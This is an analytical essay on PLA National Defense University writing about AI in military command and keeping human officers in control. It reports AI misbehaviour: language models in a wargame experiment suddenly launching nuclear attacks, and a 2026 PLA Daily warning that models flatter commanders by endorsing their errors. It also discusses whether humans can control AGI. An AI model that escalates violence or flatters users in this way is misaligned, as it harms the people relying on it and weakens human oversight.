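# PLA National Defense University Writings on Human–Machine Relations and Human Control in Command

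## The university, the primacy of people, and the vocabulary of control

China's National Defense University (NDU), in Beijing, educates the senior officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Deng Xiaoping ordered its creation in 1985. It answers to the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Chinese Communist Party commands the armed forces, and its scholars help write the army's theory of war. Since about 2016, a growing part of that theory has addressed which parts of a commander's work artificial intelligence can take over, and why a human officer should still make the final decision and answer for it. Two older doctrines support the commander's final authority: Mao Zedong's teaching that people, not weapons, decide wars, and the Party's absolute leadership of the army. They give different reasons for keeping machines subordinate, and both reasons are weaker than they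 first seem.

### NDU and its neighbours

NDU teaches joint command, the direction of operations that combine several services. Its permanent professors are serving officers and uniformed civilians, most of whom have doctorates but little recent experience in operational units, according to *Theory Meets Practice* (Blasko 2026). Since 2022 NDU has also brought in commanders, political commissars and senior staff officers, all colonels or above, to teach for two years at a time. The PLA tried a similar scheme in 2003–4. By 2009 about 12 percent of the faculty came from operational units, but the scheme then lapsed, reportedly because the officers who took the posts did not get promoted. So an NDU professor's account of how a commander will work with a machine is usually theory from someone who has not commanded troops recently.

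Writing from two other PLA institutions is easy to mistake for NDU's. One is the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), a research body founded in 1958 that began by developing a Marxist military science, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's "New" Academy of Military Science*. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, treat it as the PLA's top research institute. AMS and NDU each publish a book called *Science of Military Strategy*, so the title alone does not show which institution wrote a passage.

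The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), in Changsha, is a technical university. The programme for 48 African officers who visited in 2026 covered supercomputing, the BeiDou navigation satellites and AI, according to China Military Online's *African military officers visit Chinese PLA National University of Defense Technology* (2026). NUDT also builds command software. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, credits it with War Skull, a decision-support system for wargames.

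The PLA university can be confused with the US National Defense University in Washington, which belongs to the Pentagon's education system and has its own centre for studying the Chinese military. That centre produced *Chinese Military Reform in the Age of Xi Jinping* (Wuthnow and Saunders, 2017), published by "National Defense University Press". Both universities also have an institute abbreviated INSS, the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the American one and the Institute for National Security Studies at the Chinese one. The American institute's *Areas of Expertise* page lists a 2025 book on Chinese thinking about US intervention, published by "NDU Press".

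### What the texts can show

None of the public writings is an order. The PLA put a trial outline for joint operations into force in late 2020 but has not published the text. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (Metcalf, 2022) found plenty of Chinese research on the ethics of military AI but no public official PLA policy. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Military Think Tanks*, scholars at NDU and AMS usually advise the leadership in closed meetings and internal reports, so their published essays are distinct from that advice.

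A textbook is good evidence of what an institution teaches its officers, but not of what the army has decided to do. A journal paper presents its authors' argument, often indirectly. According to Metcalf, a PLA researcher who worries about accountability for autonomous weapons will summarise Western scholars who share that worry, because recommending policy is the Party's business. One 2021 NUDT paper on the ethics of such weapons cited no Chinese publications.

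*PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, has more authority because the Party vets it and the whole army receives it. An essay published there shows that the Party lets officers hold that view in public, but not that the Party has adopted it. In March 2021, for example, the paper ran a column in which two contributors, Liang and Hong, took nearly opposite views on whether unmanned systems would come to dominate war, and it left the question open.

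### A drone group finds a target

PLA theorists divide modern war into stages. Mechanized warfare relies on engines and armour, and informatized warfare on sensors, networks and precision weapons. Intelligentized warfare, the stage they see arriving, is built on AI and autonomy, with machines doing much of the observing, planning and fighting. National plans and leadership guidance endorsed it as a goal in 2017, according to Kania, but it is still more an expectation than a present condition. In 2020 a PLA spokesman conceded that the army was a long way from robust capabilities even for informatized war (Qi 2022, *'Smart' warfare and China–U.S. stability*).

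How much the machines may do alone depends on the human's role. Suppose a dozen drones are searching a stretch of coast, and the software on one classifies a parked vehicle as a missile launcher.

With a human in the loop, the group sends the picture to an operator and circles. It cannot attack until the operator approves, so it does not attack if the radio link fails.

With a human on the loop, the group begins its attack on its own while the operator watches and can call it off. If the operator is slow or distracted, the group destroys the launcher. The usual argument for this arrangement is speed. Qi gives the example of defence against hypersonic missiles, where waiting for approval could take too long.

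When the human is out of the loop, the group attacks and nobody can intervene during the task. A person may still have chosen the stretch of coast, the types of target and the hour of launch.

These labels apply to individual tasks, so one weapon can have several. The same drones may navigate without anyone being able to steer them but still need permission to fire. Being in the loop also does not guarantee a human much influence. Qi warns that the machine will shape what the human sees and believes before the human decides. The software discards thousands of images and shows the operator on the coast just one, labeled "launcher". Approval may then be a formality, which is the worry behind the international demand for meaningful, rather than nominal, human control.

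Kania judges that PLA writers have approached the choice among these positions more pragmatically than their American and NATO counterparts, asking which arrangement brings an operational advantage rather than treating traditional human control as an absolute requirement. This is a little surprising, since the PLA's official philosophy puts people first.

### People, not things

Mao set out the philosophy in *On Protracted War*, lectures he gave at Yan'an in May and June 1938, a year into the war with Japan. He was answering Chinese who thought Japan's superior arms made defeat certain. He argued that weapons are an important factor in war, but "it is people, not things, that are decisive". Because military and economic power needs people to wield it, he counted morale and political organisation in the balance of strength along with weapons. Later Chinese writers added that people also make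 the weapons.

This is a reasonable reply to defeatism, but it does not establish the commander's final authority. Mao was explaining why armies win, while the claim about command concerns who should give permission. If the drones operate with humans out of the loop and destroy the launcher with nobody able to stop them, people still designed the airframes, trained the classifier, picked the coast and launched the group, so a Maoist can consistently credit the result to people. The same is true if an operator watched or approved the strike. Because the primacy of people is compatible with all three positions, it gives an officer no basis for choosing among them.

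The addition about making weapons weakens the doctrine most, because almost any machine is compatible with it once designers count. When the doctrine concerned only the people who wield weapons, a weapon that nobody wields in battle would have been a problem for it. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found PLA writers arguing that people stay decisive in intelligent warfare because people design and build the intelligent machines. They also found a range of opinion on how much autonomy those machines should have, as one would expect if the shared doctrine leaves the matter open.

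In the 2021 *PLA Daily* column, Liang argued from the long history of people improving their weapons that unmanned systems would eventually conduct nearly all combat. Hong answered that people would always design the systems, start the wars and command the operations, and that more intelligent weapons require better commanders. But Hong based the rule that humans must hold the "right to fire" on separate grounds: the law of war, the civilians whom American drones had killed, and the danger that remote killing makes war easier to begin. This ethical argument does not depend on Mao's ideas, and Metcalf points out that nothing in it is peculiar to the PLA.

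A better Maoist argument starts from people's "conscious dynamic role", which Mao stressed in the same lectures and which means their capacity to read a situation and act on it creatively. If that capacity wins battles and machines lack it, the commander should be involved in the decision. Kania notes that the PLA still asks its frontline commanders for "subjective initiative". But this argument makes human control depend on a comparison of abilities, which can change. Since 2015 the PLA's own leaders have complained of "five incapables", meaning that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. These complaints give the PLA a motive to hand machines the work in which human judgment is supposed to excel.

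A blunter attack came from outside the PLA. Jia Yushu (2020), in *现代化战争中的人和装备* ("People and Equipment in Modernized War"), wrote from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian institution. Jia allows that the formula may be harmless as abstract philosophy. Applied to real wars, he thinks, it is laughable, because its users treat it as sacred dogma and never say which people they mean. He tries three candidates:

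- The people who operate the equipment. This was true of swords, Jia says, but intelligentized war eliminates these soldiers first.
- The people who develop it. Their importance keeps growing, but they do not fight and cannot settle the outcome.
- The people who own it. They can raise armies and start wars. But each side has owners, and only one side wins, so the result comes down to what equipment each side has.

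According to Jia, "people" does not refer to anyone in particular. He gives the example of Guan Yu, the general of Chinese legend famous for his crescent blade. When men fight with blades, their skill decides the outcome, but Guan Yu would readily give up his blade for a machine gun. Jia argues that people still matter in this case because the gun embodies the accumulated thought and labour of everyone who made it possible. He expects the decisive human contribution to shift from the user to the designer, and equipment eventually to become the fighter itself.

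Jia's question is a good one because the drones' operator, the engineers who trained the classifier and the state that owns the group are all "people", and a rule that favours one may exclude the others. His own answer is weaker. If owners cannot be decisive because both sides have them, neither can equipment. His list also has no separate place for the commander, whom PLA writers on command most often have in mind. To meet his objection, those writers would have to say that "people" means the officer in charge and defend that choice without relying on the formula.

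Qi reported in a Peking University journal in 2021 that a human-oriented outlook still prevailed over technological determinism in the Chinese military. He traced this outlook to traditional military thought and Marxist philosophy, and observed that even operations specialists eager to see machines come "alive" had not completely rejected it. He based this on an informed reading of the literature, citing authors on both sides, and not on a survey of officers. His finding does not refute Jia's complaint about dogma, because a dogma would also be widespread. Officers who agree that people come first can still disagree about whether drones should need permission to act.

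### The Party's reason

The primacy of people is the principle that soldiers matter more than their weapons in winning wars. Party control is a separate principle, which requires soldiers to obey the Party. Mao also stated it famously in 1938, when he said that the Party commands the gun and the gun must never command the Party. Because this principle is about obedience rather than what wins wars, it would apply even to a machine that fought better than any officer.

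Metcalf's review centres on Party control. He explains that the PLA treats military ethics as a political subject, in which right conduct follows from the Party's guidance. Autonomous weapons are hard to fit into this system because at some point the operator gives up control to the software, which he says current PLA doctrine does not accept. PLA writers share other armies' worries, including who answers for a machine's mistake, but Metcalf says their "overriding challenge" is to gain the benefits of autonomy while giving the Party the absolute control it demands.

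That ranking is Metcalf's inference. None of the PLA texts he examined on AI ethics discusses the Party, an absence he finds conspicuous. He suggests that the Party's role may be too obvious to need stating, which is plausible given how indirectly these authors write. It is also possible that they were working from Western literature on autonomous weapons, where the Party does not come up. There are too few texts to settle the question, and the main support for Metcalf's reading is what the PLA says about ethics and loyalty in general.

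Even if he is right, Party control need not put a human in the loop, because it requires only that the drones do what the leadership wants. A human operator is one way to ensure that, but operators can panic, misunderstand or disobey. The Party might prefer software that reliably follows orders from Beijing to a colonel who acts on his own initiative. Party control does rule out machines whose behaviour nobody can predict. Metcalf expects that the PLA will probably field lethal autonomous weapons once it is satisfied that it can control them, whatever China declares in public.

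## 2016 to 2022: dividing command work between officers and machines

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. A year later it beat the Chinese world champion, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen, and censors barred Chinese websites from streaming the match live. The PLA held high-level seminars on the Lee match. As Kania pointed out in *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017), the PLA was taking lessons from a game, though it usually takes them from other countries' wars.

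AlphaGo used one neural network to evaluate positions and another to choose moves. It learned from human experts' games and then by playing against itself, and it found tactics that human players had not anticipated. According to China Brief's *Learning Without Fighting* (2019), Chinese strategists concluded that a machine could devise better stratagems than a person in a contest much like a war game. This posed a problem for the Maoist case for human commanders, according to which people should be strongest at devising stratagems. Kania found that some PLA thinkers went further and expected a battlefield "singularity", when machine combat outpaces human thought and a human in the loop becomes a liability.

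Major General Hu Xiaofeng led the development of war games at NDU. China Brief reports that he was working on adding AI to them and on new ways to support commanders' decisions. A smarter "blue force", the PLA's name for the side that plays the enemy, would make exercises more realistic. In papers from 2016 and 2017, Hu treated AlphaGo as both a breakthrough and a source of challenges for command systems and war gaming.

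Go differs greatly from command. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and everyone agrees who won. A commander works from partial and sometimes false reports, gives orders that units may misunderstand, and serves a political purpose that can shift during the battle. AlphaGo could also easily play itself over and over. Nobody can repeat a war that way, and the PLA has not fought one since 1979.

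### Seven games to one

In September 2017 NDU's Joint Operations College hosted the first national forum on AI and war gaming, where Prophet 1.0, a program from the civilian Chinese Academy of Sciences, beat human teams seven games to one without human help. In December it beat top teams three to one. If the sides were evenly matched, Prophet would win by seven to one or better about 3.5 percent of the time, and by three to one or better about 31 percent of the time. The September result is therefore fair evidence that Prophet was better at that game, but the December result adds little on its own.

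In April 2018, another program, Xiao Yi, from the rocket developer China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, reportedly beat players from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University six to two.

These programs had mastered war games, which is a narrower skill than command. The organisers began with simple land battles and planned to move on to naval, air and cyber ones. The designers of a war game decide in advance what each unit can see, how far it can move and how likely it is to hit. A program can learn those rules and exploit them, including the unrealistic ones. In war, enemies forge reports and do things that no designer listed, and subordinates get tired and frightened. No one has to answer for the casualties in a game, but responsibility is a central part of a commander's final authority. China Brief suggests that the PLA may overestimate how far lessons from war games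 apply to war.

### Two essays from NDU

Li Shijiang, Yang Ziming and Chen Fenyou, of the same Joint Operations College, published an essay in *PLA Daily* on 26 July 2018 on meeting intelligentized warfare with new concepts. Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a survey from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, reports that they defined it as war "supported primarily by AI technologies and methods". They argued that scientific advances change weapons, new weapons change how armies organise and fight, and eventually the form of war changes. In their account, gunpowder and then the steam engine did this, and AI will do it next. China Brief's *A Smarter Battlefield* quotes a *PLA Daily* article of the same date, probably this essay, which predicted "entirely new models of command and control".

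The history explains why command might change, but not who should decide what. It also doesn't fully support the argument. Infantry took up firearms and remained central to armies for centuries, even though gunpowder, in Iida's paraphrase, made the old infantry and cavalry obsolete. Officers could likewise keep their place while most of their work changes, which is roughly what other PLA authors later proposed.

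In *PLA Daily* in January 2019, Li Minghai of NDU's National Security College credited people with creativity, flexibility and initiative, and machines with speed, precision and freedom from fatigue. People would therefore make the high-level decisions that need some artistry, and machines would process the data. But he thought that if neural networks kept advancing, AI might eventually make strategic decisions with no human involvement. Not all NDU scholars, then, regarded the commander's final say as a fixed principle. Readers of China Brief could easily miss this because it introduces Li as an analyst from *PLA Daily*, while Iida gives his post at NDU.

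### A decision in five steps

Most PLA writers expected a less drastic change, human–machine collaborative decision-making, in which machines process information and propose options while officers judge and decide. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found human–machine teaming in 34 of the 52 Chinese articles they surveyed from October 2017 to December 2020. Iida lists several competing terms for the idea and takes the variety as a sign that its advocates had not agreed on the details.

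Several authors' proposals fit together into one process. Suppose a brigade has to stop an enemy column from crossing a river.

1. **Sensing.** Drones, satellites and radio intercepts supply data on the column. In February 2020 an article in *PLA Daily* (2020) proposed that machines do most of the data cleaning, searching and pattern recognition, with people assisting. Its author contrasted informatized war, with "people in the loop", with intelligentized war, with "data in the loop". The brigade's officers still say what they need to know.
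2. **Assessing.** Software merges the reports and estimates that the column will reach the river at dawn. Zhou Guohui, Liu Wenshu and Zhang Jian (2022), in a *PLA Daily* article whose byline gives no institution, call AI the battlefield's "all-source analyst". They want it to pick out the enemy's confusion, mistakes and weak points. The commander has to judge whether the column is a feint.
3. **Generating options.** The system drafts three plans and runs each through a simulation. Zhou and his co-authors want this testing to improve a plan before anyone acts on it. The commander sets the aim and the limits, such as leaving a certain bridge standing.
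4. **Choosing.** The commander accepts a plan, changes it or rejects all three. Zhou and his co-authors put the principle as people leading and machines assisting.
5. **Supervising.** As the fighting develops, the system forecasts results and proposes new movements. The commander watches and intervenes when something looks wrong.

The commander's authority is most visible at the fourth step, but Qi's warning about machines shaping what people see applies to the earlier steps. If the software has mistaken a feint for the main attack, all three plans will be designed for the wrong attack, and choosing freely among them will not correct the mistake. To have real control, an officer needs to see some of the evidence behind the assessment and be able to challenge it.

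How much the officer does also depends on the level of command. Yuan Yun and colleagues at AMS proposed a division in *PLA Daily* in April 2019, which Iida summarises:

| Level | What AI may do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Take the central role, with command authority in air, missile and network defence | Direct command when the politics are sensitive, the objective is special or the environment is complex |
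| Campaign | Take over part of the planning, assignment of duties, choice of targets and allocation of resources | The rest of that authority |
| Strategic | Assist | Personnel, when fighting starts and stops, weapons that can cause mass casualties, and the final decision |

Yuan and colleagues leave decisions to machines where human reactions are too slow, and to people where a mistake would be gravest. These criteria can conflict. Missile defence, for example, needs very fast reactions, but shooting at the wrong aircraft could widen a war. The exception for sensitive cases is meant for such conflicts, but it works only if someone recognises in time that the case is sensitive.

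Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that most writers kept people in command at the strategic level and loosened their control lower down, while a minority expected machines to replace people completely. None of the 52 articles they reviewed proposed AI as a remedy for the "five incapables", the PLA's complaint about its weaker commanders. By 2022 three researchers from the PLA's Unit 61001 had come close, arguing that algorithms could give commanders of average intelligence the genius of history's greatest, according to CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022), a newsletter from an American research organisation. Commanders who relied on algorithms to this extent would be poorly placed to overrule them.

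### The 2020 textbook

The *Science of Military Strategy*, which NDU revised in August 2020, carries more institutional weight than NDU professors' newspaper essays. NDU's deputy commandant, Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, led the drafting team, and earlier editions were part of the curriculum for officers at senior colonel and above. Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University compared the new text with the 2017 edition in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (2021). He found that the drafters cited the shift towards intelligentization as one reason for the revision. They added a passage on how informatized local wars were steadily acquiring intelligentized features and made intelligentization a requirement in most of the chapters on individual services. In the navy chapter, for example, they now call for research on "intelligentized equipment".

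The additions Wuthnow describes on this subject concern equipment and the character of war, and he mentions no passage that divides decisions between officers and machines. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads much more into the book, including the idea that victory will depend on machine intelligence and human–machine collaboration. But Mayer cites the whole volume for this rather than a specific page, and presents intelligentized warfare as the book's dominant paradigm, whereas the passage Wuthnow quotes still classes the wars in question as informatized. The textbook is good evidence that NDU wanted senior officers to take AI seriously, but it does little to establish that NDU had any rule on human control.

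The drafters' additions about people concerned loyalty. A new section on wartime political work covers unifying the troops' thinking and keeping Party organisations strong. The drafters thought that enemy psychological warfare and attempts to incite defection were growing more intense as war became informatized and intelligentized. Because the section treats soldiers' minds as something the enemy can attack, it fits the Party's reason for control better than it fits Mao's confidence in people. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, in *Unmasking the Devil in the Details*, considers the book's influence on PLA leaders almost impossible to gauge.

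### From approving to watching

A May article in *PLA Daily* (2021) gave figures to support loosening human control for the sake of speed. It listed how long the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting had taken in recent wars: about three days in the Gulf in 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, drones found and struck targets almost in real time. The author concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience now looked dull and slow.

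The last figure describes individual strikes; nobody planned the Karabakh campaign in real time. Azerbaijan's best-known drones in that war, Turkish-made TB2s, also had remote crews. The example shows that putting the sensor and the missile on one aircraft saves a great deal of time, even when a person still decides to fire. It supports Yuan and colleagues' proposal to hand some tactical work to machines, but provides little evidence about campaigns or strategy.

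Another *PLA Daily* article, which CNA reported in April 2022, predicted that the pressure of speed and technology would lead to the human on the loop, which its title called the "development trend" of intelligentized command systems. The article described the human in the loop as an intermediate stage, in which computers take over some command tasks but still interact constantly with people. As the machines became more reliable, people would trust them more and stop controlling them directly, but commanders could still step in to change an operation's direction, targets or speed. CNA does not give the authors' institution, so the article should not count as NDU's view.

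The weak point is the move from reliability to trust. People can trust a system more than it deserves, and a good record in exercises is little evidence of how it will perform against an enemy trying to deceive it. An earlier article in *PLA Daily* (May 2020) had warned that corrupted data could defeat AI algorithms and that attacking an opponent's systems is normal in war. Its author feared that human supervision could weaken greatly or disappear, from tactics up to strategy. With less time to react, each side would be more tempted to strike first. The author still expected armies to go ahead, because no major power would risk falling behind its rivals.

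In another *PLA Daily* article that CNA covered in the same issue, a researcher at the PLA Naval Research Academy argued that people would remain essential to unmanned operations however autonomous the systems became. In the researcher's account, people plan the mission and decide when and how to use the machines. They redirect the machines as conditions change, then judge the results and adjust the next mission. They also have to write the limits set by the laws of war into the algorithms, monitor the machines and be able to intervene.

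The researcher wants people to redirect machines because present-day autonomy is limited, a reason that better software would remove. The legal reason would remain, because even a more capable machine needs someone to set lawful limits and answer for any violations. But the two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. The human the naval researcher considers essential could hold the on-the-loop job that the other authors forecast. Whether one person can do that job remains a practical problem.

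### Three proposals a minute

For example, a hypothetical officer supervising a system that proposes strikes might need 20 seconds to examine each proposal properly, and so could examine three a minute. If the system made 30 proposals a minute, 27 of them would go unexamined.

If a machine makes 30 proposals a minute and an officer needs 20 seconds to check each one, 27 go unchecked every minute. With a human in the loop, those proposals wait for approval. After ten minutes 270 are waiting, and the commander will be under pressure to approve them in batches. With a human on the loop, the unchecked proposals go ahead. If one in every 30 is a serious mistake and the officer cannot tell which, checking three at random will catch it only one time in ten. Even then, the strike may be over before the officer finishes the check. Ten officers could keep pace in principle, if the proposals did not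 affect one another and no officer needed rest.

PLA authors offer several remedies. The on-the-loop article proposes three-dimensional displays, virtual reality, voice commands and eventually direct links between brain and machine. These interfaces would help, but one that halved the examination time would still leave 24 proposals a minute unexamined. The naval researcher wants a unified training programme with extra AI courses, and incentives to keep experienced operators in the service. Training should improve the officer's judgment of the proposals he does see, but it cannot make him ten times faster.

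Other remedies take effect before the officer sees a proposal. Zhou, Liu and Zhang want checks for false, forged and poor-quality data, along with better models and databases, because bad input produces bad output and officers cannot easily see why a machine reached its answer. In April 2022 CNA's newsletter reported that *PLA Daily* authors had called for testing intelligent command systems against actual command parameters. The naval researcher's legal limits also work this way, since the officer does not have to catch a strike on a hospital that the software cannot propose. These measures reduce bad proposals without adding to the officer's workload, but they shift some control from the commander in battle to the engineers and lawyers who set up the system.

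The most direct way to reduce the officers' workload is to decide which proposals need human review. Zhou, Liu and Zhang want the PLA to define the level, scope and degree of AI's role in command and to bring in human judgment at key moments. If only three of 30 proposals a minute need examining, one officer is enough. But someone has to define the key moments before the battle, and at that rate software has to sort the proposals. If the software mistakes a politically sensitive target for a routine one, no officer will examine that proposal.

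## 2023 to 2026: an AI commander in the laboratory and the commander's final say in print

Prophet 1.0 and its rivals played war games to win, but in May 2024 a team at NDU's Joint Operations College revealed a program designed to make decisions as a human commander would, with human weaknesses. In its simulated wars, the program holds the supreme authority that most PLA writers reserve for people. Meanwhile, *PLA Daily* was printing more and more articles insisting that the human commander have the final say. The articles gave several reasons, some of which will last much longer than others.

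### A commander that forgets

*Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia Chenxing, Ming and Ge, 2025) addresses a shortage of human players for the simulations in which the PLA tests its plans for large joint campaigns. When the simulated battle takes an unexpected turn, someone has to act as the senior commander and change the plan, and the existing software could not do this. Real senior commanders are few and busy, according to Casawi's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, which retells a newspaper report on the project. With a "virtual commander", researchers can run the same campaign many times without human players.

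The design follows naturalistic decision-making, a branch of psychology that studies how experienced people choose under time pressure. They usually recognise a situation as similar to an earlier one and take the first course that seems workable, without comparing options. The virtual commander also searches its memory for a similar case and accepts a satisfactory plan instead of looking for the best one. Its memory has a size limit, and when the memory is full the program discards some of its knowledge to imitate human forgetting. Its default personality is a calm, seasoned strategist, but the researchers can adjust it. Casawi illustrates the range of styles among PLA generals with Peng Dehuai, who took risks in Korea, and Lin Biao, who avoided them.

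Programming the virtual commander to forget helps staff reject plans that work only under a commander with a perfect memory. Suppose a plan succeeds in 800 of 1,000 runs under a cautious virtual commander and in 450 under a bold one. The staff would then know that its success depends on who is in charge, and they could change it before a war. They would have to treat those numbers with care, since the PLA has fought no recent war that would show how its commanders behave.

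The program has complete authority in these games, commanding forces from every service without human intervention. The human is out of the loop only in the sense that no person plays the games. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, the original South China Morning Post report, describes the program as strictly confined to a laboratory in Shijiazhuang. Chen attributes this confinement to Party control, under which only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA and humans keep command at headquarters.

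In their abstract, Jia Chenxing and colleagues present the program as a tool for testing plans. They do not mention confinement, though the word "cage" suggests that they are holding back something that could otherwise take command. The simplest explanation for why the program stays in the laboratory is that they wrote it to command simulated units, so it has nothing to command anywhere else. Party control would forbid giving it real troops, but that need not be the reason.

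Confining the program to the laboratory also limits its authority more than its influence. If officers use its results to choose among real plans, it helps shape a campaign without commanding real units. Officers may discard a plan that does badly in the simulation before the human commander sees it.

### Rong and Hu on machines that match people

In January 2025, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, two scholars from the same college, published a *PLA Daily* essay about machines far more capable than this one. Hu, a general, had led NDU's work on war games. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in all areas. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", but the essay spells it out once and then uses the English abbreviation, which its translator takes as a sign that Rong and Hu meant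 the stronger idea.

They began by rejecting the view that AI merely improves existing weapons. They conceded that cyber weapons had disappointed those who expected a revolution, but argued that AGI would speed up science and produce fast swarms of weapons that are hard to defend against.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when states misjudge each other's strength or will, so AGI might prevent wars by making better predictions. Rong and Hu replied that some wars have other causes, and that an opaque technology nobody has used in battle will create its own "artificial intelligence fog". Leaders who trust its predictions may also gamble, and if AGI favours the attacker, striking first becomes the best defence. This last point is the strongest because it holds even if the predictions are right. Two well-informed rivals could each see that whoever attacks first will win.

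They posed a dilemma about deterrence: AGI weapons will deter much less if people keep the authority to fire, but if AGI gets that authority, machines with no stake in human life will decide who dies. They cited an experiment in which large language models playing a war game suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral posture. The first claim is too pessimistic. Nuclear deterrence works even though political leaders keep the decision to launch, because enough weapons would survive an attack for those leaders to use. Human authority weakens deterrence only when the decision, or the signal that carries it, would come too late.

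Rong and Hu then asked whether people could control AGI at all. They quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one, and they left the question open. Later in the essay, however, they insisted that AI must remain under human control. One reason was their fear that people would misuse AI in moments of passion, but giving a commander final authority does not protect against his own temper. Another was that AI would need oversight because it learns from biased humans, but its overseers may share the bias. Their better reason was that nobody can outsource ethical and political questions to a machine. People have to decide what a war is for, because a forecast cannot settle that question.

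Even this reason shows only that people ought to keep control, while Hinton doubts whether they can. If they cannot, the duty to control AGI becomes a reason not to field it. Rong and Hu did not draw that conclusion. They recommended embracing AGI boldly but cautiously, strengthening oversight, and guarding against a surprise attack by an adversary using AGI.

They also asked whether war would still be war if machines fought it without bloodshed, or if AI broke an enemy's will through language and faked images. They answered that war's form might change but that it would still compel an enemy to submit. They located its essence in "human nature", the product of culture, history, behaviour and values. They accepted that AGI might reinterpret the classics of military theory but argued that it could not grasp the practical side of war. They did not explain why a machine could not learn that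 side from exercises and combat records.

The essay shows that senior NDU scholars could write in the army's own newspaper about the loss of human control. The translator found no visible follow-up. PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 moved to practical matters such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### Creativity, responsibility and flattery

On 31 December 2024, three weeks before Rong and Hu's essay, another *PLA Daily* author argued that AI cannot replace human decisions in battle because it lacks self-awareness, according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) reported the author's view that commanders adapt and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI stays within the limits of its algorithms and often lacks originality.

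This argument, like the Maoist appeal to people's "conscious dynamic role", weakens as AI improves. Rong and Hu themselves wrote that large models fed with classic works could offer views "not without originality". It is also unclear why command requires self-awareness. If self-awareness means the ability to review and correct a plan, software has some of that ability, and if it means conscious experience, the author would have to explain how that makes a plan better.

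The same author wanted humans to plan and AI to execute. That division could leave decisions to kill to machines, because an officer could write the whole plan and have no say over a particular strike. The article also endorsed human–machine collaborative decision-making, which would give the officer that say.

DT Next reports that the December author also faulted AI for being unable to answer for its decisions. According to *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026), a 2025 article in *PLA Daily* made this argument more fully, saying that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Because an army cannot court-martial software, the argument would hold even if a machine were a better general than any person.

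But responsibility does not require a human to make every decision. A brigade commander already answers for strikes that a platoon leader ordered without telling him, and he could answer for a machine's strikes too. Unlike a machine, though, the platoon leader can also be punished, so he has his own reason to be careful. When a machine makes the decision, all the blame falls on people. That gives the commander good reason to test the machine, limit what it may attack and keep records, but not necessarily to approve each shot. To be responsible and not merely blamed, he also needs the time and evidence to judge what he is answering for.

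The remaining argument is that machines make mistakes that people need to catch. An enemy can deceive them with decoys or false data. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports a June 2026 warning in *PLA Daily* that models may also endorse blatant errors to suit a user's preferences. In command work, the warning said, this would distort assessments, hide alternatives and confirm choices already made. It happens partly because developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, and people often like to hear that they are right.

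Flattery by the system is hard to correct through the commander's final authority, because the error starts with the commander. Suppose he wrongly believes that the enemy will cross at the northern bridge and asks the system to assess that view. The system agrees, so he becomes more confident and uses his final authority to defend that bridge. He would do better to ask where the enemy will cross without giving his own opinion, or to have a separate staff question the system's answer.

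A machine's unreliability is a reason to check it, but not to overrule it every time. If a system identifies the right bridge nine times in ten and an officer does so eight times in ten, an officer who follows his own view whenever they disagree will be right eight times in ten, the same as if he had no machine. To improve on the machine, he has to know when it is likely to fail, for instance because the enemy is jamming its sensors, and that takes good testing. Chinese experts have doubted whether the PLA's testing is robust enough, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

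### How often the newspaper repeats it

Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, counted how often *PLA Daily* asserts the commander's final authority. He searched more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and narrowed them to about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control.

| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention AI | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
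| Articles that assert the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3-fold |

The rise from 45 to 153 mainly reflects the newspaper's increased coverage of AI. At the 2018 share, 2025 would have brought about 117 such articles, so only about 36 of the 108 extra ones reflect greater insistence. Articles linking AI to command, a closer comparison, roughly tripled, and relative to them the change is smaller still. The figures do support Lim's more modest point that enthusiasm for AI has not crowded out the commander. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reported an example of that enthusiasm in April 2026, when a *PLA Daily* commentator urged the army to integrate AI faster after the US-Israeli campaign against Iran.

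Lim matched keywords and nearby phrases rather than having anyone read and classify the articles. He says the numbers therefore measure how often the paper frames the issue in certain ways and are not a close interpretation of each article. One of his example expressions, "human-in-the-loop", also occurs in writing that expects the human's role to shrink, such as the 2022 article that treated it as an intermediate stage. A keyword search could count such an article as support and miss one that defends the commander in unusual words. The counts also cover writers from across the PLA, so they don't measure opinion at NDU.

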